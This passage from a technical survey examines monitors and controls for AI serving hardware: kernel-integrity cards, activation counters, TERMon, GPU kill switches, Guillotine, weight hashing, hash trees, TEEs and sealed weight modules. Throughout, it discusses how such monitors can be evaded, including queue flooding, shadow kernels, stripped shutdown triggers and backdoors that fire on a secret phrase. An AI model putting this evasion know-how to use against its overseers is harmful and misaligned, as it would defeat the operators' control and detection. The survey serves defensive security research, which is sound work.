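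KI-Mon's circuit also drops new events when its 16-event queue is full, so an attacker might be able to hide a malicious write by first flooding the queue with harmless ones. A bus monitor misses Rowhammer attacks, as RATA's timestamps do.

### A processor core reserved for the monitor

An add-in card depends on other hardware to deliver the right memory. *Monitoring Integrity Using Limited Local Memory* (Kinebuchi, Butt and colleagues, 2013) cites an attack by Rutkowska on AMD machines that corrupted the memory controller's map of addresses. A card that requested the kernel's memory then received data the attacker had chosen.

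Kinebuchi and colleagues instead gave the monitor one of the machine's own processor cores. This core can halt the others, which can't halt it or access its small private memory.

The private memory held only 548 KB, too little for the whole monitor. The researchers left 16 MB of the monitor's code and data in ordinary memory, where a rootkit could alter them, and used the private memory to store a 20-byte hash of each of the roughly 4,000 pages. The core checks a page's hash whenever it brings the page in, and runs code only from the private memory. A careful implementation would copy the page first and then hash the copy, because otherwise an attacker could change the page between the check and the copy. This lets 80 KB of hashes protect 16 MB of software, and the same method might work for a filter that is too big for a security chip. The hashes don't stop an attacker from reading the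 pages, but the researchers suggest that encryption could.

No such hardware existed, so the experiments used a four-core machine emulated in software. The monitor scanned the system once a second and detected every rootkit tested, given a suitable rule for each one. It also detected when a rootkit altered one of its own pages. The slowdown was at most 4% when the workload needed three cores, but up to about 25% when it could have used all four, because the monitor occupied one. On a server with 100 cores, losing one would matter much less.

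The monitor can't read the other cores' registers, including the register on each core that holds the address of its page tables. A rootkit could build an altered copy of the kernel, point that register to page tables that lead to the copy, and leave the original for the monitor to inspect. Kinebuchi and colleagues describe this attack as hypothetical and suggest searching unused memory for a second kernel, but they didn't build that defence. Copilot can't read registers either.

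### From raw memory to meaning

Suppose a monitor on a card has to check that the output filter's alarm threshold is still 0.8. The monitor can read only bytes at physical addresses, so the check requires knowing which bytes hold the threshold, how they encode a number, and whether the filter reads its threshold from there. Researchers call the difference between the bytes and their meaning the semantic gap.

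On the PCs of the time, Linux kept much of the kernel's virtual memory in the same order as physical memory, so Copilot could find a physical address by subtracting a constant, 0xc0000000, from the virtual one. Copilot found the kernel's page tables this way and then used them to find everything else, including the modules, which were scattered around memory.

It also relied on Linux never moving kernel memory to disk. Linux can move the memory of an ordinary application, such as an output filter, to disk unless the operator prevents it. The filter's memory addresses may also change each time it starts.

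A monitor that follows lists and pointers also needs the definitions of the kernel's data structures. An update can change these definitions, and a monitor with outdated ones may read the wrong field. An attacker can cause the same kind of error by making the kernel use a structure in a way the monitor is not designed for. Lee and colleagues concede that KI-Mon is vulnerable to such attacks, and suggest adding a program on the host that works with the monitor.

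Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) monitored firmware in a similar way, adding instructions to the code on the main processor so that it sends information about its behaviour to an isolated coprocessor. The developer of an output filter could likewise have the filter send the monitor its current threshold and each verdict. This requires changing the software, which Copilot avoided. A compromised filter could also send false information, so the monitor would need independent evidence to compare with the messages.

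### BARE-AI's counters

A monitor inside an AI chip can avoid much of this problem by measuring the model's activations as they pass through the hardware. In BARE-AI, Rahaman and colleagues propose counters that do this for each layer of a neural network. They record, for example, the share of activations close to zero and how often extreme values occur. Before deployment, the operator runs the intact model and stores its normal statistics. While the model is in service, a small classifier on the chip compares the current statistics with the stored ones to detect flipped bits in the weights.

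An attacker who can flip bits in the weights might try to flip bits in the monitor as well. Rahaman and colleagues argue that this would be difficult. The weights are so large that they have to be stored in DRAM, a dense type of memory that Rowhammer affects. The monitor takes up only a few kilobytes, so it fits in a different type of memory on the chip, which Rowhammer doesn't affect and ordinary programs can't address.

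The second reason is cost. A standard error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%, and can correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two. For a 4 KB monitor, that takes 512 bytes. For a model with 140 GB of weights, it takes 17.5 GB. An attacker who flips several bits in the same group can defeat this code, and stronger codes need more space. To correct $t$ flips in a group of $k$ data bits, a common type of code has an overhead of about

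$$r = \frac{t \, \log_2 n}{k},$$

where $n$ is the length of the group including its check bits, and engineers round the logarithm up. Correcting four flips in 64 bits takes 28 check bits, an overhead of 44%. That is less than 2 KB for the monitor but 61 GB for the model. Rahaman and colleagues could also afford to build three copies of the classifier and take a majority vote, which would add less than 4% to the area of the smallest chip they considered.

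A small monitor takes far fewer resources to harden than a model does. But error correction adds the same percentage of overhead to both, and much server memory already uses a code with 12.5% overhead, so overhead doesn't rule out basic error correction for a model's weights. Hardening the monitor also doesn't make its judgments more accurate, and someone who compromises the firmware that configures the counters can still lower the thresholds or turn the counters off.

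Nobody has yet built the chip. Rahaman and colleagues emulated the counters in software on a GPU to measure detection, and estimated the hardware costs with chip design software. In the main tests, BARE-AI detected 88% to 98% of attacks on image models, but only 74% of those on the language model BERT-Large and 82% of those on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Bit flips in the least significant part of a number were the hardest to catch, at 70% to 75%, though they do the least damage.

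These detection rates come from a combination of three large classifiers, but the hardware overhead figures are for a tiny neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, that is meant to replace them on the chip. The paper doesn't report separate detection rates for this smaller version.

False alarms would be a problem too. In tests with a few random flips, the monitor had a false alarm rate of 3% to 4%. If the same share of ordinary requests set off an alarm, the example server with 200 requests per second would have six to eight false alarms every second. An operator could perhaps use the counters to decide when to hash the weights, but not when to stop the service. The monitor also makes inference about 10% slower, or 6% with fewer counters, which is expensive on a large platform.

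BARE-AI can try to repair a model by resetting suspicious weights to their layer's average. This worked well for image models in most tests. But after 100 flips reduced Llama's accuracy from 67.3% to 22%, the repair raised it only to 27%. A serving platform would do better to reload the weights from storage.

### TERMon's ternary patterns

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor built partly on an FPGA. The monitor uses eight measurements: two from the input, three from the activations and three from the output. One of the output measurements is the probability of the model's top answer. The researchers ran 50,000 clean images through a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, and recorded the normal range of each measurement for each class. The monitor flags an answer if any measurement is outside its normal range for the class the network chose.

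The monitor is called ternary because each symbol in its stored patterns can be 1, 0 or "either". Suppose a measurement has thresholds at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its normal range for cats is between 3 and 7. The circuit writes a 1 for each threshold that the measurement exceeds and a 0 for the others, so a value of 6 becomes 1110. This matches the pattern for cats, which is 1, 1, either, 0. A value of 8 becomes 1111 and doesn't match. The circuit makes all these comparisons in parallel and produces a result within two clock cycles. Its thresholds and patterns take up only 720 bytes.

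The test network had about 600,000 32-bit weights. Sateesan and Dushku made 18 damaged versions of it by flipping random bits in the weights. Eight versions were as accurate as before, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their answers, the same as for the intact network. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their answers.

Ignoring harmless flips is deliberate and makes sense on a satellite, where reloading a model takes a lot of resources. On a serving platform, an operator would want to know about even a harmless flip, because it might be the first sign of an attack.

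TERMon raises an alarm when it has flagged two of the last three answers. At 200 answers per second, this rule would cause a few false alarms every minute on an intact network. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four of the last six would reduce the rate to one false alarm per 9.2 million answers, or about one every 13 hours, if the flags are independent.

The TERMon experiments covered only one small network and random bit flips, not flips chosen by an attacker. They also assumed that nobody tampers with the monitor or its measurements. In the prototype, software on the board's ordinary processor takes the measurements and sends them to the circuit, so an attacker who controlled that processor could send normal values instead. TERMon also does not replace an input filter, since it flagged only 16.1% of the altered images that fooled the network with one attack method and 1.3% with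 another.

The patterns would also need to change for language models, because pattern storage grows with the square of the number of classes. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens instead of ten classes would need about 40 GB. Using one range for all classes would avoid this, and it detected damaged weights just as well in the tests.

Both TERMon and BARE-AI would probably miss a change that makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase, because the model's activations on all other requests could look normal.

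### Stopping the model

A monitor may also need to be able to stop the model in a way that the host's software can't block. In the Princeton senior thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted external monitor sends a trigger. The circuit watches data moving from the caches to memory, at a point that the operating system and the model can't observe. The trigger is a 64-byte encrypted message, which the circuit authenticates with a secret key stored on the chip. A counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old trigger.

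Forzani implemented the circuit in hardware design code for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not make a chip. He confirmed that the circuit authenticated triggers and rejected replays. Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 GHz, and the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

The shutdown trigger has to reach the GPU in its ordinary data, where an attacker might recognise and remove it. Forzani tried hiding it in natural sentences that only a language model could decode, but a statistical test could pick out the sentences, and the decoding looked different from normal inference. If the trigger doesn't arrive, the GPU keeps running, whereas a watchdog that requires regular approvals would stop the GPU if an approval didn't arrive. The secret key is also a risk, because anyone who steals it could shut down the GPUs that use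 it.

In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a much more extensive separation. Some processor cores run only the model's software and others run only the hypervisor, and each group has its own memory. Private connections let the hypervisor's cores pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. The model's cores have no connection to the hypervisor's memory. Access to a model core's registers would let the monitor see which page tables the core was using, which would close the gap in Kinebuchi and colleagues' design.

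The model also can't use a GPU, disk or network card directly. It writes a request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core decides whether to carry it out. If the hypervisor's cores and the administrators' console stop receiving each other's regular signals, the system powers down and disconnects its cables. Five of seven administrators must agree to loosen the restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. In the most extreme case, the system would destroy its own hardware by fire, flooding or other means.

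Mickens and colleagues propose Guillotine but report no prototype or measurements. Sending every GPU request through another core could add a lot of overhead, because a serving engine launches many short GPU programs for each token. The proposal also leaves open how to recognise misbehaviour. The design sends evidence to a separate detector and acts on the detector's decision, so a poor detector would make the rest of the system much less useful.

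### What each design can read and do

| Design | What it can read | Can it act? | How it interprets the data | What the researchers built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Main memory, at intervals | Raises an alarm | Page tables, known addresses and hashes | Working card in a PC |
| Vigilare | Writes to fixed regions | Raises an alarm | Treats any write as suspicious | Hardware prototype |
| KI-Mon | Writes and their values, plus memory on request | Raises an alarm | Whitelists and rules about kernel data | FPGA |
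| Limited local memory | Main memory, but not other cores' registers | Halts the other cores | Hashes and rules about kernel data | Software emulation |
| BARE-AI | Statistics of activations | Can halt part of the chip or reset weights | Classifier trained on normal and attacked models | Software emulation and a circuit design |
| TERMon | Eight measurements per answer | Raises an alarm | Normal ranges | Decision circuit on an FPGA |
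| Princeton kill switch | Data written to memory | Disables or slows the GPU | Recognises an authenticated trigger | Verified circuit design |
| Guillotine | Registers, memory and all device requests | Pauses, changes or shuts down the model | Leaves this to a separate detector | None reported |

Copilot has some of the best evidence in the table but can't stop attacks, while Guillotine can do the most but has no experimental evidence. A more powerful monitor is also more dangerous if someone compromises it. An attacker who took over Copilot's card could hide a rootkit, while one who took over Guillotine's hypervisor cores could rewrite the model's memory.

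### From test boards to GPU clusters

The small prototypes are good evidence that a monitor on separate hardware can keep working after an attacker takes over the kernel, and that it can detect brief changes if it watches writes. Neither result depends much on the size of the machine.

A monitor for a GPU would also have to be much faster. If KI-Mon's bus carried 32 bits per clock cycle, it could move at most 200 MB per second. A current data-centre GPU moves several terabytes per second, over ten thousand times as much, through many parallel memory channels that would each need a tap. But the weights don't change while they are in service, so Vigilare's simple rule might be enough for them. A circuit in the GPU's memory controller could raise an alarm at any write to their addresses without checking the values. None of these experiments tested this on a GPU, and such a circuit would still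 miss Rowhammer.

False alarms also become more frequent as the number of servers grows. TERMon's stricter rule would cause one every 13 hours on a single server, but about one every 46 seconds across a thousand servers. A language model makes a prediction for every token, so checking each prediction would produce many more false alarms.

Monitoring is harder when a large model is split across several GPUs. Each monitor measures only part of the computation, and its normal ranges depend on how the engine divides the work. Ordinary changes in traffic might also shift those ranges, a question Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. Stopping one GPU can also stop every other GPU working on the same requests. A more informative test would run one of these monitors for several weeks on a group of GPUs serving a large language model, with real changes in traffic and a team trying to alter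 the weights unnoticed.

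## Model weights: the cost of checking them and the limits of a check

A large model's weights can take up 1 TB. The example checker hashes the 50 MB filter in 5 ms, or 10 GB per second, and at that rate one pass over the weights takes 100 seconds. That is tolerable for data that never change while the server is running. But a pass could take longer, because many processors hash more slowly than they read, and because the weights are in GPU memory, which a checker on the server's main processor can't read quickly.

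### How long it takes to hash a terabyte

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a processor takes several minutes to hash 100 GB with SHA-256, a common hash function. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The estimates may differ because they assume different processors, since recent ones have special instructions for SHA-256.

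They propose hashing the weights on the GPU instead, which avoids moving them back over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the processor. They put the link's speed at 32 GB per second, though a full-width link of the latest generation they discuss should manage about twice that. They wrote their hash programs for Intel's GPUs and say the time for 100 GB drops from minutes to seconds. In one place they claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte.

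The largest model timed in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) was GPT2-XL, an older language model that takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on a processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. An NVIDIA workstation GPU was up to 269 times faster, with the largest gain for a function called SHA3. If the 26 seconds was also for SHA3, the GPU hashed the model in about a tenth of a second, or 89 GB per second. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller, about 52 times on an A100 data-centre GPU, because the processor has special instructions that speed up that function. A rate of one millisecond per gigabyte would be over ten times faster than the best of these results, so an operator should measure the rate before planning a schedule around it.

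| Method | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised hash in Huang and colleagues' prototype | 2.7 MB/s | 4.3 days |
| Slowest processor hash in Gan and Ghodsi's tests | 0.33 GB/s | 50 minutes |
| Example checker | 10 GB/s | 100 seconds |
| Copying over PCIe, before any hashing | 32 GB/s | 31 seconds |
| Fastest GPU hash implied by Gan and Ghodsi's tests | 89 GB/s | 11 seconds |
| Reading fast GPU memory, without hashing | 3 TB/s | 0.3 seconds |

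A model of this size runs on several GPUs, and each can hash its own share. With eight GPUs at 89 GB per second, a full pass takes 1.4 seconds. Checking every minute would use 2.3% of the GPUs' time, and checking every hour would use 0.04%. At 200 requests per second, though, 720,000 requests could run on altered weights between hourly checks.

The memory needed for a check depends on how the hash program reads the weights. GPU software scatters a model's layers across memory, and copying them into one block before hashing takes as much free memory as the model itself, which a busy server rarely has. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest method hashes each layer in place and needs only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL.

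Engines often change the weights as they load them, for instance by splitting them among GPUs or converting them to a more compact number format. The hash of the file on disk then doesn't match the hash of the weights in memory. An operator would need a separate reference hash for each layout in use, produced on a machine they trust.

### Who computes the hash

Making the check fast is easier than making its result trustworthy. The host's driver launches the hash program on the GPU and passes back the result, so someone who controls the host's kernel could skip the program and return the expected hash.

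Mixing a fresh random number into each hash prevents an attacker from replaying an old one, but the attacker may still have the original weights on disk and can compute the correct hash from those. The hash therefore has to run on hardware or firmware outside the attacker's control.

Gan and Ghodsi's system covers tampering at any point before the weights reach GPU memory, such as on a public model-sharing site or in the user's storage. It wasn't designed to protect weights after loading, and it assumes that the machine doing the check is sound. Their timings are still useful for planning checks during service.

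Spoczynski and Melara assume a stronger attacker, who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, the storage and the network. They trust Intel's processor, the GPU and TDX Connect, a protected channel between the two. TDX Connect was not yet available when they wrote, and they listed hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features.

The example code also reads the model file twice, once to hash it on the GPU and again to load the model into ordinary memory. An attacker who controls the storage could swap the file between the two reads. A safer loader would read the weights once into protected memory, hash them there, and run that copy.

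### Hash trees

A single hash of 1 TB shows that something has changed but not where, and checking even one layer means hashing everything again. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids both problems. The checker divides the weights into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair,

$$h_{parent} = H(h_{left} \,\|\, h_{right}),$$

and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes and give each block to a separate GPU thread, which is where most of their speed comes from. An ordinary hash has to process the data in order, so it can't divide the work this way.

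At that block size, 1 TB makes about 122 million blocks and a tree with 27 levels. To check one block, the checker hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each level, and compares the final value with the root. That takes 27 stored hashes of 32 bytes each, or 864 bytes. The whole tree takes up nearly 8 GB, but only the root needs protection, because if an attacker alters a stored hash, the final value no longer matches the root.

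When a developer retrains one layer, the build system has to recompute only the hashes between that layer and the root. A tree can also narrow down where the damage is after a failed check, so the operator can reload one layer instead of the whole model. The operator should still investigate before reloading, since the attacker may be able to make the same change again.

### Checking only a sample

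With a tree, a checker can test a few randomly chosen blocks at a time. Suppose an attacker has altered $k$ of the model's $N$ blocks and the checker draws $n$ at random. Each draw misses the altered blocks with probability $1 - k/N$, so the chance of catching the change is about

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n.$$

With the 1 TB model divided into a million 1 MB blocks, the example checker can sample 10,000 blocks per check. It then reads 10 GB, which takes one second.

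| Altered blocks | Chance of a catch per check | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | About 298 |
| 13 | 12% | About 23 |
| 100 | 63% | 3 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 1 |

Sampling works very well against an attacker who swaps in another model or retrains the original, because such changes affect a large share of the blocks. A few well-chosen bit flips are much harder to catch this way, since the attack that ruined an image classifier with 13 flips would touch at most 13 blocks.

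Sampling is an inefficient way to find a single altered block. Over 298 checks, the checker draws almost three million blocks and still misses the change 5% of the time. One full pass reads all of the model's one million blocks and is certain to find it.

The checker can get the same certainty in small steps by shuffling the list of blocks and working through it, 10,000 at a time. At one check per minute, this finds a lasting change within 100 minutes, and in 50 minutes on average. Independent random draws at the same rate take 100 minutes on average, and about five hours to reach a 95% chance of finding the change. However, with a shuffled list, an attacker who can see which blocks the checker reads could alter a block after it has been checked and restore it before the next round starts. A sensible design would probably use most reads for the shuffled list and a few for random draws, so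 that any block could be read at any time.

Sampling also makes cheating easier if the attacker controls the program that answers the checks. To answer a full check from the original file, the attacker has to read 1 TB from disk in time, but a sampled check requires reading only 10 GB.

### Re-running requests on a trusted machine

An operator can also test the weights by checking the server's replies. After the server has answered, the gateway picks a small share of requests at random and sends them, with the replies, to a trusted machine that has a verified copy of the model. If that machine wouldn't have given the same reply, something is wrong with the server. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions proposals to do this recomputation inside TEE-protected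 virtual machines. The TEE matters because the trusted machine sees users' prompts.

The checking machine already has the whole reply, so it can process all the tokens in one pass and calculate how likely the approved model was to produce each one. This usually takes much less time than generating the reply one token at a time.

However, two servers running the same unaltered model may give slightly different probabilities and occasionally choose different words. GPUs round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on which other requests they are processing. The comparison has to tolerate these differences, and a careful attacker might keep an alteration's effects within the tolerance.

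Suppose the gateway re-runs one request in 1,000, or one every five seconds on the example server. If an alteration visibly changes 1% of replies, the formula for sampling blocks applies here too, and 298 re-runs, or about 25 minutes of checking, give a 95% chance of detecting it. If the altered model instead misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and the attacker sends ten such prompts a day, the chance of re-running at least one of them is about 1% per day. A full hash would find the altered weights on its next pass even if nobody had used the phrase yet.

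A hash, however, checks only the weights. A re-run also tests the engine, the system prompt, the cache and the routing, since a fault in any of them can change the reply. It can also expose tampering that has ended. If someone altered the weights for one minute yesterday, a hash taken today would not detect it, but the logs contain 12,000 requests from that minute, and the operator can re-run any number of them. The gateway has to record the replies and choose the samples itself, because a compromised server would submit only replies that would pass.

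### Why read-only weights can still leak

Everything so far concerns integrity. As with private keys, neither a write lock nor a hash stops anyone from copying the weights.

Theft also defeats the platform's monitors, because the thief can run the model on other machines, where no filter screens the replies. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, but Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few training examples removed them while the model kept its abilities.

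A narrow connection is the simplest obstacle to copying. Gloria Z points out that a network cable's bandwidth limits how much data anyone can send through it, even if the software is compromised. If the example server sends 200 replies a second at 2 KB each, it needs 0.4 MB per second. At that rate, sending 1 TB of weights would take 29 days, even if the thief sent nothing else. A thief could first shrink the weights to a quarter of their size by storing them less precisely, but sending them would still take a week. The limit works only if that cable is the only way out, but a server also needs a fast inbound connection to load a new model.

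### Releasing the key to an approved machine

To keep the weights from the people who run the servers, the model's owner encrypts them and gives the key only to machines that prove what software they are running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design that works roughly like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key server. The encrypted weights can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
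2. The host starts a loader program in a TEE. Other parties may inspect this program, so it contains no secrets.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the loader's hash and the public key.
4. The loader sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key server.
5. The key server checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved programs. If it finds it, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
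6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The signed attestation must include the public key. Otherwise, the host could attach its own public key to a genuine attestation, forward both, and receive a data key that it could read.

The weights then have to reach the GPU. Some GPUs have their own TEE, which accepts encrypted weights and keeps the decrypted ones in the GPU's private memory. An operator can instead attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE, but the weights then travel from the processor to the GPU unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't fully secure.

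Choosing where to put the key server is hard because each option has a drawback. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the service's rules. A server on the owner's premises avoids that risk, but the owner must build it securely and verify attestations correctly. The third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's guidance as requiring this for the two highest of its five security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable governments. This option is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key.

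The owner also has to keep the list of approved programs up to date. If the owner retires a loader because of a security bug but leaves its hash on the list, an attacker can start the old loader, exploit the bug and get the weights. This is the rollback attack again, and here the owner can stop it by deleting the old hash. It is also a mistake to approve a loader that can start in debug mode, because that mode lets the host watch what the loader does. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. An unexpected request for the key then gets no answer.

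Losing the stored file is a risk even if it is encrypted, because a thief can keep the weights for years and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to break.

### What protected inference costs

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slows inference on a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The largest loss came with 128 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. Most of the overhead in inference usually comes from encrypting the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU, so the slowdown is greater for many small jobs than for a few large ones.

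The vendor ran these tests on its own product, with one model and with serving software that engineers had adapted to the encrypted mode. An operator with older serving software may see a larger slowdown. But the worst result in these tests would reduce the example server from 200 requests per second to 185, which is a modest loss for keeping the cloud provider's staff away from the weights.

Attestation adds nothing to this overhead because it typically happens once, at start-up. Even when the model runs inside a TEE, an operator needs a timed hash to detect later changes to the weights.

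### A standard for handing weights to customers

The same method can protect a model on a customer's own hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE has released as a developer preview. The manifest is meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure, where a contract alone can't stop anyone from copying the weights.

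The owner signs a list of conditions that the receiving machine must meet. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its processor, and its GPU if the conditions require it, then produce attestations that tie together the challenge, the hash of the running software and a key for the reply. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the vendor hasn't revoked any certificates, and that the evidence is fresh. If anything doesn't match, the weights stay encrypted.

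The owner can also withdraw access later, but a server that has already decrypted the weights can keep running without the broker. The effect of withdrawing access therefore presumably depends on how often the server has to request the key again.

OPAQUE says it ran the whole exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public can try much less of it. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. A suite of 91 tests checks the protocol's logic using artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing all 91 is a good sign for the code but doesn't test the hardware, so an owner has to run a separate test on the machines that will receive the weights.

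The standard also can't detect whether someone has extracted an attestation key from a chip. An attacker with the key can sign a false statement about any software, and the signature is as valid as a real one. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to published physical attacks on TEEs.

### Encrypted weights that an attacker can still alter

Depending on the cipher, encryption may also protect integrity by preventing an attacker who can't read the weights from choosing what to write. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes a design that keeps weights secret very efficiently but doesn't detect changes to them.

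Tessera is for phones and small AI boards, on which the processor and the AI accelerator share memory. Naskar first showed why such devices need protection. On an NVIDIA Jetson board, a program with root privileges looked up where the weights of three models were stored and read every byte directly from memory, without exploiting any bug.

In Tessera, the shared memory holds only encrypted weights. A circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them, and the decrypted values exist only briefly in the accelerator's internal memory. The cipher generates a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream $K$, from a secret key and the memory address. The encrypted weights are

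$$C = M \oplus K,$$

where $M$ is the original data and $\oplus$ flips each bit of $M$ for which the matching bit of $K$ is 1. Applying $K$ again restores $M$. Because the keystream depends only on the key and the address, the circuit can compute it while it waits for the memory. On three test machines, the cipher took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and a memory access 39 to 72, so the decryption would be nearly free. Naskar projects about 98% of the normal memory speed from these timings, using a model of the circuit, since nobody has built the chip.

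Suppose an attacker who can write to the shared memory flips some bits of $C$, marked by the 1s in a pattern $\Delta$. The circuit then computes

$$(C \oplus \Delta) \oplus K = M \oplus \Delta,$$

so exactly the same bits flip in the decrypted weight. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original value. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format in which eight bits set the scale of the number. Flipping the highest of those eight turns a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, and nearly all weights are small enough for the same flip to make them enormous. Moving encrypted data to a different address doesn't set off an alarm either. The circuit decrypts it with the wrong keystream and passes meaningless numbers to the accelerator.

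Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design, and sketches a solution. Each piece of data would carry a MAC, which the circuit would check on every fetch, and a hash tree would protect the MACs. If a MAC didn't match, the circuit would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator.

The storage and bandwidth needed would depend on how much data each MAC covers. One 16-byte MAC for every 64 bytes would add 250 GB to a 1 TB model. One for every 4 KB would add only 4 GB, but the circuit would have to fetch all 4 KB to check any part of it. That wastes bandwidth in small image models, where some layers read as little as 128 bytes at a time. It should waste less in language models, whose main layers read at least 4 KB at a time in Naskar's examples. Weights may also not need the tree, which mainly stops an attacker from restoring an old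 value along with its old MAC. Weights have no old values until the model changes, so a MAC that covers the address and the model's version would probably be enough.

For a serving platform, a check on every fetch would be better than any timed hash. The accelerator would never compute with an altered weight, so an attacker couldn't gain anything by altering a weight and quickly restoring it. The check would also catch Rowhammer attacks.

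### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case. The rest of the platform could send the module prompts and receive replies, but it would have no command for reading out the weights.

The weights would be kept in memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for prompts and intermediate results. Fixed circuits would connect the two and let nothing else through. A separate monitor on the chip would confirm that the chip was performing only valid operations. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or driver, and Gekker and colleagues hope this simplicity would make it possible to prove its most important security properties mathematically. Such a proof is probably infeasible for an ordinary processor.

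The module would thus protect both integrity and secrecy, and would require trusting much less than a TEE does. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among possible AI security projects and confidential computing fourth.

But the full module is probably several years from production. It needs a new AI chip that can only do inference, and a case that resists attacks by well-equipped government laboratories. Companies working on such cases estimate it will take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target slowdown of less than 10%, but there is no prototype yet to compare against it.

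Even a perfect case would not stop someone from collecting enough of the model's replies to train another model to imitate it. Gekker and colleagues suggest adding noise, withholding the model's written reasoning and returning fewer details about each token's probability. These measures would also make the service less useful to honest customers, and how to limit what the replies reveal without reducing their usefulness too much is still an open problem.

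A sealed module would also be harder to monitor. Any hardware counters, and any probes that read the model's activations, would have to be inside the module. The module's designers would have to decide early what a monitor may report, because every extra output is another possible leak.

### Weights built into the chip

A manufacturer could also build the weights into the chip's circuits. No write command could change them, and Rowhammer wouldn't work because the weights wouldn't be stored as electric charge in memory cells. The server would have no weights to load, so attackers couldn't swap the file in storage, and there would be little tampering left to detect with a timed hash of the weights. An attacker could still alter the KV cache, the engine's settings or the filters, which would remain in ordinary memory.

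The gain in secrecy is less certain. The weights can't leave over the network if the chip has no circuit for reading them out, but the company that makes the chip has to know them. A well-equipped laboratory might recover them by examining a chip under a microscope. And anyone who steals the chip can run the model, unless the chip requires a key.

Gloria Z doubts that such chips would meet the industry's needs, because each model would need its own specially manufactured chips, and companies keep releasing new models and changing their designs. Demand also shifts between models, and an operator can load a different model onto an ordinary GPU in minutes.

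Security can also require changes to the model. If researchers found a hidden backdoor in it or a reliable way around its safeguards, the operator couldn't retrain it and would have to replace every chip, keep using the flawed model behind stricter filters, or switch it off. The chip could include some writable memory for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. The example checker could hash a 1 GB adapter in a tenth of a second, so protecting it would be fairly easy. But an attacker who got past that protection could use the adapter to change how the whole model behaves.

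Fixed weights might suit a monitor better than they suit the main model. A platform could build a basic filter into silicon, where no intruder could retrain it, and run a newer filter alongside it in ordinary memory. The fixed filter would become less effective as attackers learned its mistakes, but it would still catch the crudest abuse if someone disabled the newer one.

### Whether to rely on TEEs

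Until the sealed module exists, the practical choice for secrecy is mostly between using TEEs and trusting the people who run the servers. The best argument for TEEs is that operators can use them now. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written programs, but current ones can protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary software. NVIDIA's newer systems extend the protection across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the traffic between them.

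Purely mathematical alternatives add far more overhead. Gloria Z notes that proving cryptographically that a particular model produced an output slows inference by several orders of magnitude. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider computing directly on encrypted data too immature for models of this size.

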